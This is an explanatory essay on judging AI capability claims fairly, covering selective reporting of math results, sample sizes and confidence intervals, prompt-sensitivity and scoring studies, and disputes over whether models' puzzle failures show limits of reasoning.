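In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. The company put the cost at under $2,000 each. Willison noticed that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* compared this to winning €20,000 in a lottery and mentioning only the winning €20 ticket, when one might have spent €5,000 on tickets. The omission puts the cost and success rate in doubt, but the expert added that the proofs lose none of their value as mathematics.

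Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". They built a benchmark to supply the denominator, which is the number of problems attempted. Bloom chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult open problems in advance, and five models each got one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

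Astra also disproved a third conjecture, which Erdős had posed in 1931. But Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it, because the attempt had cost $405 at the prices OpenAI later published for Astra. They made extra attempts with larger budgets and reported those separately. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 for more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Announcing only those five solutions would have been accurate and far more impressive than reporting the benchmark result of two out of 68.

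The repeated attempts at individual problems also show the difference between solving a problem "at least once" and solving it "usually". Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but it solved two others in only one of three attempts. It never solved 63 problems, and it completed 172 attempts at 56 of them.

With its next release, in October 2026, OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had attempted. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises statistics on this number, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives the figures: 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems, or 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of the 4,000. OpenAI had quoted a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement.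 These rates don't mean much unless we know how OpenAI chose the problems, since easier problems would raise them.

Denominators can mislead skeptics too. Astra's 3% was a fair measurement of one model on one budget, but anyone who took it as the limit of what AI could do was proved wrong within two months. By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 benchmark problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page that tracks them. Many of those solutions were in OpenAI's release.

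### Choosing which figures to quote

People still choose which benchmarks to mention, even when each has hundreds of questions. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan went through several announcements in 2024. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on a general-knowledge benchmark with a prompt that made it reason in steps, and compared this with rivals' scores without such a prompt. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with the original GPT-4, although a newer version of GPT-4 was available that beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks used to test both.

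A company may also prefer a low figure. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of making a biological weapon. It treated the stages as five unrelated tests, which called for a stricter statistical threshold, and reported no significant effect. Chan objects that the stages were parts of one task and that the combined improvement was significant.

Commentators can make a selective figure even more selective when they repeat it. In 2026 one enthusiast repeated Anthropic's finding that its Claude Mythos model could turn bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time, compared with 1% for an earlier model. A forum critic pointed out that the test lacked some of the browser's defences and that nearly all the successes used the same two bugs. Without those bugs, the rate of full success was 4.4%. Another forum member then complained that the critic examined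 good news about AI more strictly than bad news.

### When a chosen example is enough

A single example can refute a universal claim, even if somebody picked it. If a skeptic says that no language model can contribute to research mathematics, one important new proof by a model refutes this, however many attempts failed. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls the results of mid-2026 "an existence proof" in this sense, but adds that several questions remain. If a company says that its model's rotas never leave an intensive care ward without a nurse, one rota that does so refutes the claim.

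Rare failures can matter greatly even when nobody has promised perfection. If a hospital group uses a model to produce 10,000 rotas a year, and the model makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000, the group should expect ten dangerous rotas a year. A random test of 100 rotas would miss the problem about nine times in ten. Someone who deliberately tests the model on understaffed weeks and contradictory requests is more likely to find it, so the hospital should want people to search for failures. But the hospital can't learn from such a search whether to expect ten dangerous rotas a year or one a decade.

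### Drawing a fair sample

To estimate how often a model succeeds, the managers need to define the population, draw cases from it at random, decide in advance how many to draw, and report every result. They have already defined the population as the hospital's rota requests from the past two years. They could number the requests, have a computer pick 100 at random, and publish all 100 rotas, including any the model refused to finish.

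Deciding the number of tries in advance prevents people from stopping when the results suit them. A model that succeeds half the time has a 92% chance of having more successes than failures at some point in its first 100 tries. An enthusiast who is free to stop at that point can nearly always report that the model succeeds more often than it fails.

Suppose 60 of the 100 rotas pass. The true rate is probably not exactly 60%, because another 100 requests would give a slightly different count. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. Wilson's method, a common choice, gives about 50% to 69%. The result rules out the 95% success rate the enthusiast had claimed, but the true rate could still plausibly be 52% or 68%.

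The failure rate may be above zero even if no rota fails. If the failure rate is f, the probability that none of n rotas fails is (1 − f)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when f is about 3/n. So if none of n rotas fails, a 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n.

| Rotas tested | If 60% pass, the success rate is probably between | If none fail, the failure rate could still be about |
|---|---|---|
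| 30 | 42% and 75% | 10% |
| 100 | 50% and 69% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 57% and 63% | 0.3% |

The managers would therefore need about 60 clean rotas in a row to support a success rate of at least 95%, and about 3,000 to support a rate of dangerous mistakes below one in 1,000.

Small tests also leave wide uncertainty, even when they are run carefully. The First Proof project gives AI systems ten research problems whose solutions nobody has published. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) shared OpenAI's attempts at all ten problems in the first set, which is good practice. Tao reports that expert referees gave passing grades to solutions for seven of the ten problems in the second set. The 95% confidence interval for seven out of ten runs from about 40% to 89%. A problem counted as solved if at least one of four systems solved it, so a user would have to run all four and recognise the right answer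 to reach 70%. Any single system may have done worse.

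## Choosing the system, the prompt and the settings

Results from a fair sample of requests show how one particular set-up performs. The hospital managers specified theirs in advance, including the model version and the prompt. People arguing about "ChatGPT" seldom give these details, and the products they have used may differ far more than they realise.

### Which model did they use?

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, described two groups of people who were talking past each other. One had tried a free version of ChatGPT the year before, or had seen videos of its voice mode failing at simple questions, and laughed at the mistakes. The other paid for coding agents and used them for technical work. Karpathy thought both were describing something real. OpenAI's free voice mode could get very easy questions wrong, while its most expensive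 coding agent could work alone for an hour and reorganise an entire codebase.

Willison, who quoted the argument, added that many people don't realise how old the model behind voice mode is. People naturally assume that the AI they can talk to is the company's best. When he wrote, the voice model gave its training cutoff as April 2024, which placed it in the generation of GPT-4o. A skeptic who judged OpenAI's technology by a spoken conversation that spring was judging a model about two years out of date.

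Enthusiasts who pay for the best model avoid the skeptic's mistake of judging an old one, but they can still generalise too far from coding. According to Karpathy's explanation for the gap, models had improved most in fields where a computer can check the result, for example by running a program's tests, because developers can use such checks in training. Companies had also concentrated on the work that businesses pay most for. He thought that models had improved much less dramatically at search, writing and advice. A programmer who has watched an agent rebuild a codebase has therefore seen it on the kind of task it does best, and has little reason to expect equally good advice about a tenancy dispute.

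A model's name doesn't fully specify the system being judged. The same model may or may not have web search, and it may have long instructions from the company that the user never sees. It may also have more or less room to "think", or write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) found that turning this reasoning off lowered leading models' scores on the American law school admission test by up to eight percentage points.

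### Measuring sensitivity to the prompt

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's measured performance when someone rewords or reformats a request without changing its meaning. "Draw up next week's rota for Ward 4" and "Please write the Ward 4 rota for next week" are the same request, so any consistent difference in the results comes from the wording.

The simplest measure of how much the prompt matters is the spread, which is the score with the best prompt minus the score with the worst. If ten prompts score between 55% and 66%, the spread is 11 points. But the spread can be zero even when many answers change. Suppose a model gets questions 1 to 60 right out of 100 with one prompt, and questions 21 to 80 right with another. It scores 60% both times, but 40 of its answers have changed between right and wrong. Those changes may not matter to someone who is comparing models by score, but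 they will matter to someone who has a single question to ask.

Early studies found that small changes to a prompt could have large effects on a model's score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks and found a median gap of 7.5 points between the best and worst formats. The largest gap, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Formatting could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that it would lose by at least two points in another.

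Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions themselves. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, usually with well over 100 rewordings of each instruction, for a total of 6.5 million test instances. Some changes had inconsistent effects. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had to say which of two words was longer, putting the words in quotation marks raised its score from 4% to 70% with one version of the instruction but lowered it from 55% to 24% with another.

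### Blaming the scoring

Anyone who had read only these studies could have blamed the prompt for almost any failure, but part of the effect came from how researchers marked the answers. A rigid scoring program may check for an exact phrase, or compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D without checking what the model would have written. If a prompt leads the model to phrase a correct answer differently, the prompt then appears to have made the model less capable.

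*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and scored the answers in two ways. Under rigid scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a school science test ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of four open models also became much steadier. The average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 would mean the same order every time.

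Hua and colleagues concluded that the way researchers score answers may explain more of the reported sensitivity than any weakness in the models. This is convincing for overall scores but less so for individual answers. When people marked a sample of the answers by hand, only 73% of the questions received the same verdict under all 12 templates. On a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52%.

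### How large the effect is now

Later studies also found that average performance stays stable while performance on individual questions varies. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, the first in a series on prompting from the Wharton business school, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and a smaller version 198 difficult science questions, 100 times each. Starting the prompt with "please" instead of "I order you to" raised or lowered GPT-4o's success rate on individual questions by up to about 60 percentage points, but the differences nearly cancelled out across all the questions. There is therefore little evidence for advising people to be either polite or firm.

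GPT-4o also gave different answers to the same prompt. Its pass rate was about 18 percentage points lower when all 100 answers to a question had to be right than when only a majority did. Someone who rewords a failed request once and gets a good answer may have seen only this variation.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used settings meant to remove such randomness, and had people check a sample of the rewordings. Across 13 models, rewording usually moved the average score by no more than five points. GPT-4.1, for example, went from 94.0% to 89.7% on grade-school mathematics. But rewording changed the verdict on up to 23% of questions. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports a similar result for four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Rewording had no detectable effect on their accuracy, but it changed between 8%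 and 23% of their answers.

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) gave eight fairly small open models about 20 rewordings of each problem. One of them, Phi-4, solved 93.4% of grade-school mathematics problems as originally worded. It solved 99.2% in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. No single prompt produced the 38.2% figure, so a skeptic would be wrong to quote it as the score with a bad prompt. A model with a 95% chance of solving each wording, independently of the others, would solve all 20 wordings for only 36% of problems (0.95²⁰). Some rewordings also removed content or added ambiguity. Another language model checked that the correct answer stayed the same, but Thakur and colleagues did not measure whether people would have agreed.

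At the other extreme, Ku gave reasoning models three prompts: a bare question, detailed instructions to act as an expert, and an order to reply with a single letter. The leading models' scores on 1,037 law school admission questions varied by less than one point across the prompts. They answered about 97% to 99% of the questions correctly, so a good prompt could not have helped much, though a bad one could have lowered their scores.

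Agents may be more sensitive to wording, since a misunderstanding at the start can affect everything that follows. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, rewrote tasks the way hurried people type, with abbreviations, typos and half-finished sentences. They divided the success rate on the rewritten tasks by the rate on the originals. This ratio varied widely across the 15 models, and the latest models did modestly better. Most agents handled simulated technical faults such as timeouts well, so it was odd that rewording still lowered the success rates of some. One of the two benchmarks had only 26 usable tasks, so some of the variation between models may be due to chance.

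For strong recent models answering short questions, rewording will probably move the overall score by a few points at most, though it may change the verdict on as many as a quarter of the questions. Agents are harder to predict. The newest models that Rabanser and colleagues tested came out in April and May 2026, and later ones may be steadier.

### Should I walk to the car wash?

One question in the voice-mode videos was whether to walk or drive to a car wash a short distance away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but many models recommended walking. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question under six prompts, 20 times each. With the bare question, the model was never right. Telling it to act as an expert adviser made no difference, and adding details such as where the car was parked produced six right answers.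 When the prompt instead gave it the expert role and told it to state the situation, task, action and result in that order, it was right 17 times. In all 17, the task it wrote down was mainly about the car. With everything combined in one prompt, it was right all 20 times.

Jo's first scoring program searched for the words "walk" and "drive". Most answers mentioned both, so the program scored every prompt 0%, including the one that always produced the right answer.

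The enthusiast can say that the model had the necessary knowledge all along, and the skeptic can say that nobody asks for directions like that. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) give both some support in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. They built 1,145 trick questions of this general kind, and the best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of them. Models that had failed often knew the missing fact when asked about it without the distracting task. The researchers deliberately kept questions that a strong model had got wrong, so the 54.8% figure is a poor guide to performance on everyday requests.

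Rewriting the prompt doesn't always help. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tried six phrasings of the car wash question on seven models. Six models favoured walking in all six phrasings, and one, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in all six. The test compared the probabilities of the two words as an immediate answer, so the models could not reason first. Under those conditions, switching models was more likely to give a better answer than rewording the prompt.

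### Who gets another try

People look harder at results they didn't expect, so their prior beliefs also affect how hard they work on a prompt. An enthusiast rewrites a prompt that failed, while a skeptic accepts the failure and stops. If the model succeeds, the skeptic is the one who rewords the prompt to check whether it succeeds again.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of producing a good rota each time, whatever the wording, and each try is independent. The enthusiast allows two rewrites after a failure and counts the request as a success if any of the three tries works. That gives a success rate of 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. The skeptic rewrites successful requests twice and accepts only those that work all three times, which gives 0.6³, or about 22%. Both could describe their method as careful testing. A skeptic who gave every request one try would get 60%, which is the right figure for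 people who will try only once.

*Bimodal AI Beliefs*, a forum post, suggests that this difference grows over time. Casual users test a chatbot with harder and harder questions until it makes a mistake, then dismiss it as a toy. Heavy users learn what to ask and how, get better results, and forgive the occasional error. The post offers no data, but the mechanism is plausible. Heavy users could still be wrong, because they may stop noticing how much of the work they do themselves, and people who never got good results have mostly left the group.

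Rewriting a prompt until it works is a sensible way to get a rota, but it doesn't prove that the new wording made the difference. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) separates prompt engineering, which looks for a prompt that works, from prompt science, which makes claims about prompts that a test could refute. To meet the standard of prompt science, an enthusiast who says the first prompt was the problem should run both prompts on new requests.

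### Ten prompts that are equally good

Trying many prompts can create a difference where none exists. Suppose someone writes ten prompts that are all equally good, so the model's true success rate with each is 60%, and tries each on a fresh set of 100 questions. The standard deviation of each score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 points. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the lowest is equally far below it. Since 1.54 × 4.9 is about 7.5, the best prompt should score near 67.5% and the worst near 52.5%.

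The enthusiast reports that the model scores 67.5% "with good prompting", and the skeptic reports that it drops to 52.5% "if you change a few words". Both figures come from real tests of sensible prompts, but the 15-point gap is entirely luck. If they retest the best and worst prompts on 100 new questions, they should expect each to score 60%. If each prompt had originally been tested on 1,000 questions instead of 100, the expected best and worst scores would have been about 62.4% and 57.6%.

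In Ku's study, one small model appeared highly sensitive to the prompt on a small test, but the effect almost disappeared on a larger one. With the three prompts, the model scored 53%, 60% and 70% on 77 questions, and 63%, 62% and 63% on the larger set of 1,037.

Testing every prompt on the same questions removes some of the luck, because no prompt gets an easier set. A prompt may still score best only because it happens to suit those questions, so Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking the best one on new questions.

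### Which prompt is the right one?

Real prompts do differ somewhat, and then people have to decide whose prompts should count. The hospital could reasonably ask three things.

| What the hospital wants to know | Prompts to test | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| How well will it work for managers with no training? | Requests that ordinary ward managers type | Average over their prompts |
| How well will it work after a short course? | Requests from managers who have taken the course | Average over their prompts |
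| What is the best it can do? | The best prompt a specialist finds with a stated amount of effort | That prompt's score on new requests |

If the answers are 60%, 72% and 85%, none of them is the model's "real" ability. The course raises the result from 60% to 72%, and the hospital can compare that gain with the course's cost. Enthusiasts are wrong to quote the 85% to a manager who will be typing requests between meetings, and skeptics are wrong to treat the 60% as the limit of what the model can do.

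Which figure to use depends on the purpose of the test. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the average score over many prompts for developers describing a new model, and the best prompt's score for someone building a product around one fixed instruction. A regulator who wants to know whether a model could help with a dangerous task also needs the best achievable result, since a determined user won't stop at the first refusal or confused answer. But testers can only report the score from the best prompt they have found, and somebody else may find a better one.

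A prompt can also give away too much of the answer. Whenever Claude told Jo to walk, Jo asked how the car would get washed. When Jo had started with the bare question, Claude corrected itself after this follow-up 95% of the time. But the follow-up points to the mistake, and only someone who already knows the answer would think to ask it. A fair prompt for the hospital may include an instruction to check every rule before finishing, but not the fact that Thursday's night shift is wrong.

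Finally, a prompt that works by itself may fail inside a product. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, reports that Jo's situation-and-task instructions produced the right answer in all 100 tries. The same instructions produced it in none of 20 tries inside one long prompt of the kind a commercial product uses, and in six of 20 inside another. If the hospital plans to buy a rota program that contains a language model, the managers should test that program rather than the model on its own.

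### Fixing the prompts and the effort beforehand

The managers can prevent most of these problems by deciding, before they see any results, how hard they will try. To find out how the model will do for ordinary staff, they could ask ten ward managers to write one prompt each, then run all ten prompts on the same 100 requests. Their checking program marks the rotas, so marking all 1,000 would take little work. Nobody should drop a prompt afterwards because it did badly, or add one because the results were disappointing.

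To find the best achievable result, the managers could give a specialist two days and $500 to improve the prompt, using 50 requests set aside for this. When the time or money runs out, the specialist hands over one prompt, and the managers run it once on the 100 test requests, which the specialist has never seen. If they are comparing two models, each should get its own two days and $500. Sclar and colleagues found that prompt formats which suit one model often don't suit another, so a prompt polished on the first model gives that model an unfair advantage.

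Evaluators should publish the score for every prompt, along with the average, the spread and the share of requests on which the verdict changed between prompts. Readers can't tell from a single figure whether it was typical or the best of many. *ProSA* (2024), a study of prompt sensitivity, warns that its findings could help people produce "cherry-picked evaluation reports".

Someone at another hospital should be able to repeat the test from the report alone. The report should give the full text of the prompts, the exact version of the model, the dates of the test, the product and price tier, any tools, the thinking setting, the number of attempts and the scoring program. The managers should also say what they couldn't find out, such as a company's hidden instructions to the model. "We tried ChatGPT and it got 60%" leaves out nearly all of this, and a reader who gets 80% a month later won't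 know whether the model has improved, the prompt was better or they were using a different product.

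## Deciding what a success or a failure shows

Even if the managers publish everything about their test, the enthusiast and the skeptic can agree on every figure and still disagree about what the model can do. Suppose the model's rotas nearly always pass for small wards and mostly fail for large ones. The enthusiast says that the model can write a rota and only makes mistakes when the answer gets long. The skeptic says that its training data included thousands of small rotas and that it is copying them.

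### Why failures need explaining too

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2026) think that researchers judge language models' successes and failures unfairly. Performance can be a poor guide to competence in two ways. A student may pass an exam by cheating, or know the subject and fail because of panic. Psychologists who test people watch for both problems, but Millière and Rathkopf think that people who test language models watch almost only for the equivalent of cheating. They therefore question a model's successes but accept its failures as evidence that it lacks the ability. Unless something justifies this difference, it is a bias. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that it comes from a reasonable wish to stop people from seeing human minds in machines.

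Their claim about researchers' habits is the weakest part of the argument, because they don't count how often researchers do either. Outside research, people often excuse models' failures, as the enthusiast did by blaming the prompt. Researchers also have a good reason to be stricter about successes, since a model's training data may have included the exam, while most students haven't seen it beforehand. But this doesn't justify ignoring other explanations of a failure.

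Millière and Rathkopf use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the assumption that a model which fails a test of an ability must lack that ability. They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that could make a model fail even if it has the ability.

A *task demand* is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Chatbots have miscounted the r's in "strawberry", for example, because they receive text in chunks called tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as letters.

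A *computational bottleneck* means the model can't do enough computation before it answers. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat an internal step before answering. The model had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

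*Mechanistic interference* happens when one process inside a model disrupts another. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers the way a clock does, so that 9 + 5 = 2. The network learned a method that works for any pair of numbers, but answers it had memorised earlier kept causing errors on new pairs until further training removed the memorisation.

### Two disputes about grammar

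In "The nurse that the managers trust is on leave", the verb "is" has to agree with "nurse", although "managers" is closer. Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models did. Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more nested clauses than the people had faced. This explanation is convincing because the models' failure went away when Lampinen addressed its suspected cause, the lack of preparation.

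The other dispute is harder to settle. A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, so researchers can check whether it gives "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied" without asking it to judge them. Hu and Frank compared this method with asking models which of two sentences was better English, and found that the probabilities often gave better results. They concluded that stating a judgement was an extra demand that hid the models' grammatical ability.

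Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked three models of the GPT-3 generation and 80 people whether single sentences were grammatical. The people did better. The models' answers were too often yes, and they changed when the question was repeated. Hu and colleagues re-examined the sentences in pairs by comparing their probabilities, and reported nearly perfect results. Leivada's team replied by looking for a cut-off probability that would separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. For the two models they checked first, even the best cut-off sorted only 60% and 58% of the sentences correctly, about the same as the models' own answers.

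A probability cut-off was never likely to work well. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so long sentences and sentences with rare words get low probabilities even when they are grammatical. Comparing two nearly identical sentences removes this problem. But people can judge a sentence by itself, and the paired test doesn't show that a model can. Hu and colleagues showed that the models' probabilities were sensitive to grammar. Dentella and colleagues showed that the models were poor at saying whether a sentence was correct, which matters more to someone who wants a proofreader.

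Hu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 gave better judgements than people. Leivada's team suspected that the test sentences were in GPT-4's training data, since they were online by then. Each team found an auxiliary explanation for the result it didn't expect.

### Analogies in an altered alphabet

Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3 did as well as people, or better, on most of their tests of analogies such as "If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a follow-up study in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a keynote lecture in 2025. She and Martha Lewis rewrote the problems using invented alphabets, with some letters in a different order or symbols in place of letters. People solved these about as well as the originals, but GPT models did much worse. Lewis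 and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

Webb and colleagues replied that the new problems require counting positions in the alphabet, and that language models counted badly unless they could run a computer program. People can look back at the alphabet on the page. One could test this reply by printing a number beside each letter. If the models then did as well as they had with the ordinary alphabet, counting was the obstacle.

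Difficulty with counting letters probably wasn't the only cause of the models' lower scores. Lewis and Mitchell also altered problems that used grids of digits and short stories, and in most cases the models' scores again fell more than people's did. Trouble with counting letters doesn't explain why a model would do worse on the stories.

The models in these disputes are now several generations old, so their scores are no guide to what current ones can do.

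### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025 with Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made longer or shorter. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and rearranging blocks.

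The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero past a certain size. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, but models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they were well under their output limits. Giving them the solution method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

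Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, made three main objections. The models may have run out of space to write all the moves. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet the models got zero for failing to solve it. Several models could write a short program that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, although Lawsen admitted running too few trials for a firm result.

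The objection about River Crossing was right. The revised Apple paper leaves out puzzles with six or more pairs, but it points out that models had already mostly failed at three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

The objection about space is weak. Lawsen's own corrected estimate is that 64,000 tokens are enough to write out the moves for 12 disks, but most models collapsed before nine. He then argued that models choose to stop early, and cited one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues found that models typically made an illegal move around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. If the models had only stopped early, the moves they did list would have been correct.

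Other researchers removed the limit, and the models still failed. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that no model used up its budget of 30,000 tokens, so lack of space was not the main problem.

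Dellibarda Varela and colleagues got very different results from Apple's when they tested Gemini on solvable versions of River Crossing. Gemini reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this moves everyone in 197 crossings. Gemini had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, a puzzle with few solutions. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and relying on it could mislead enthusiasts as well as skeptics.

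### What a sudden collapse means

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six later models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and again found sudden drops in performance. They argue that genuine reasoning would get worse gradually, so a sudden drop points to pattern matching.

Their own formula undermines this. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes L moves without a mistake with probability pᴸ. For the Tower of Hanoi, this gives:

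| Disks | Moves | Solved if 99% of moves are right | Solved if 99.9% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | Under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Under 0.01% | 2% |

Someone who understood the puzzle perfectly but slipped once in every 100 moves would also usually solve it with five disks and usually fail with eight. A sudden drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether a model is reasoning.

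However, random slips don't explain everything Apple found. Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. If it slipped at a constant rate, the first mistake would not come earlier in a longer puzzle. Something about the larger puzzle made Claude worse at the early moves, and neither side has shown what it was.

The point of collapse also depends heavily on the system. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that GPT-5 could carry out 2,176 steps of a simple task in one reply, but Gemini 2.5 Pro only 120. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that divided the work into small steps and completed more than a million of them without a mistake, about as many as 20 disks need.

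Lawsen and Shojaee and colleagues still disagree about what the 15-disk program shows because they were testing different claims. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to find out whether models could carry out the steps themselves, and they object that the program is so well known that models have probably seen it in training. Lawsen regards writing out 32,767 moves as typing rather than reasoning. If they had first agreed on a claim to test, as the hospital managers did, they could have settled whether it was true.

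Apple's narrow finding that those models could not reliably write out long solutions by themselves still holds. The suggestion of a fundamental barrier went well beyond that finding, and 11 months later OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Successes can mislead as badly as failures. In 1904, people in Germany hailed a horse called Clever Hans as "the first thinking animal". Hans answered questions about arithmetic, clocks and music by tapping a hoof. Observers suspected his trainer of signalling to him, but Hans could answer without the trainer there, and an official study judged his abilities genuine.

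The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found the explanation by 1907. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, and when he couldn't see the questioner's face. He stopped tapping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression. Removing the trainer had ruled out one kind of cheating, but any questioner could give Hans the cue.

A follow-up question can give a model the same kind of cue, as Jo's question about the car wash did. To prevent this, someone who doesn't know the answers could ask the questions, or the user could ask the same follow-up after every answer, right or wrong.

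A model can also succeed because the test questions were in its training data. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that people scored higher on a 2025 American mathematics competition than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the 2025 questions were easier. Models, however, did worse on the 2025 questions. One possible reason is that more of the 2024 questions were in the training data. Developers seldom publish that data, so outsiders can rarely prove this.

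Even a new question may be too similar to an old one to test a model's reasoning. In a familiar riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of his injured son, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, compare this with people who say that Moses took two of each animal on the Ark, without noticing that it was Noah. Memory of the original riddle explains both the right answer to it and the wrong answer to the altered version. Solving the original therefore shows very little about a model's reasoning, and a model that fails the altered version may still reason well about a story it doesn't recognise.

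Mitchell wants researchers to design experiments that could expose such explanations, as psychologists do with babies. A 2007 study found that infants preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. Another group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced only after it had been helped. When the group made it bounce after being pushed down instead, infants preferred the puppet that pushed it. The original team's lead author challenged the second group's experiment in 2015, and in 2024 a study by 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell complains that AI researchers rarely run such checks, partly because conferences tend to dismiss repeat studies as unoriginal.

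### When a strange method is a bad method

A model may get the right answers by a method that no person would use. Millière and Rathkopf call it *mechanistic chauvinism* to assume that such a method can't be general just because it isn't human. A model that has learned a procedure that works for all numbers can add, however odd the procedure looks, whereas a model that only stores a huge table of sums can't, because it fails on any sum outside the table.

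Millière and Rathkopf accept human thought as a place to start looking, but not as a requirement. People might object that it has to be the standard because it is the only clear example we have. But if "reasoning" means whatever human brains do, models lack it by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

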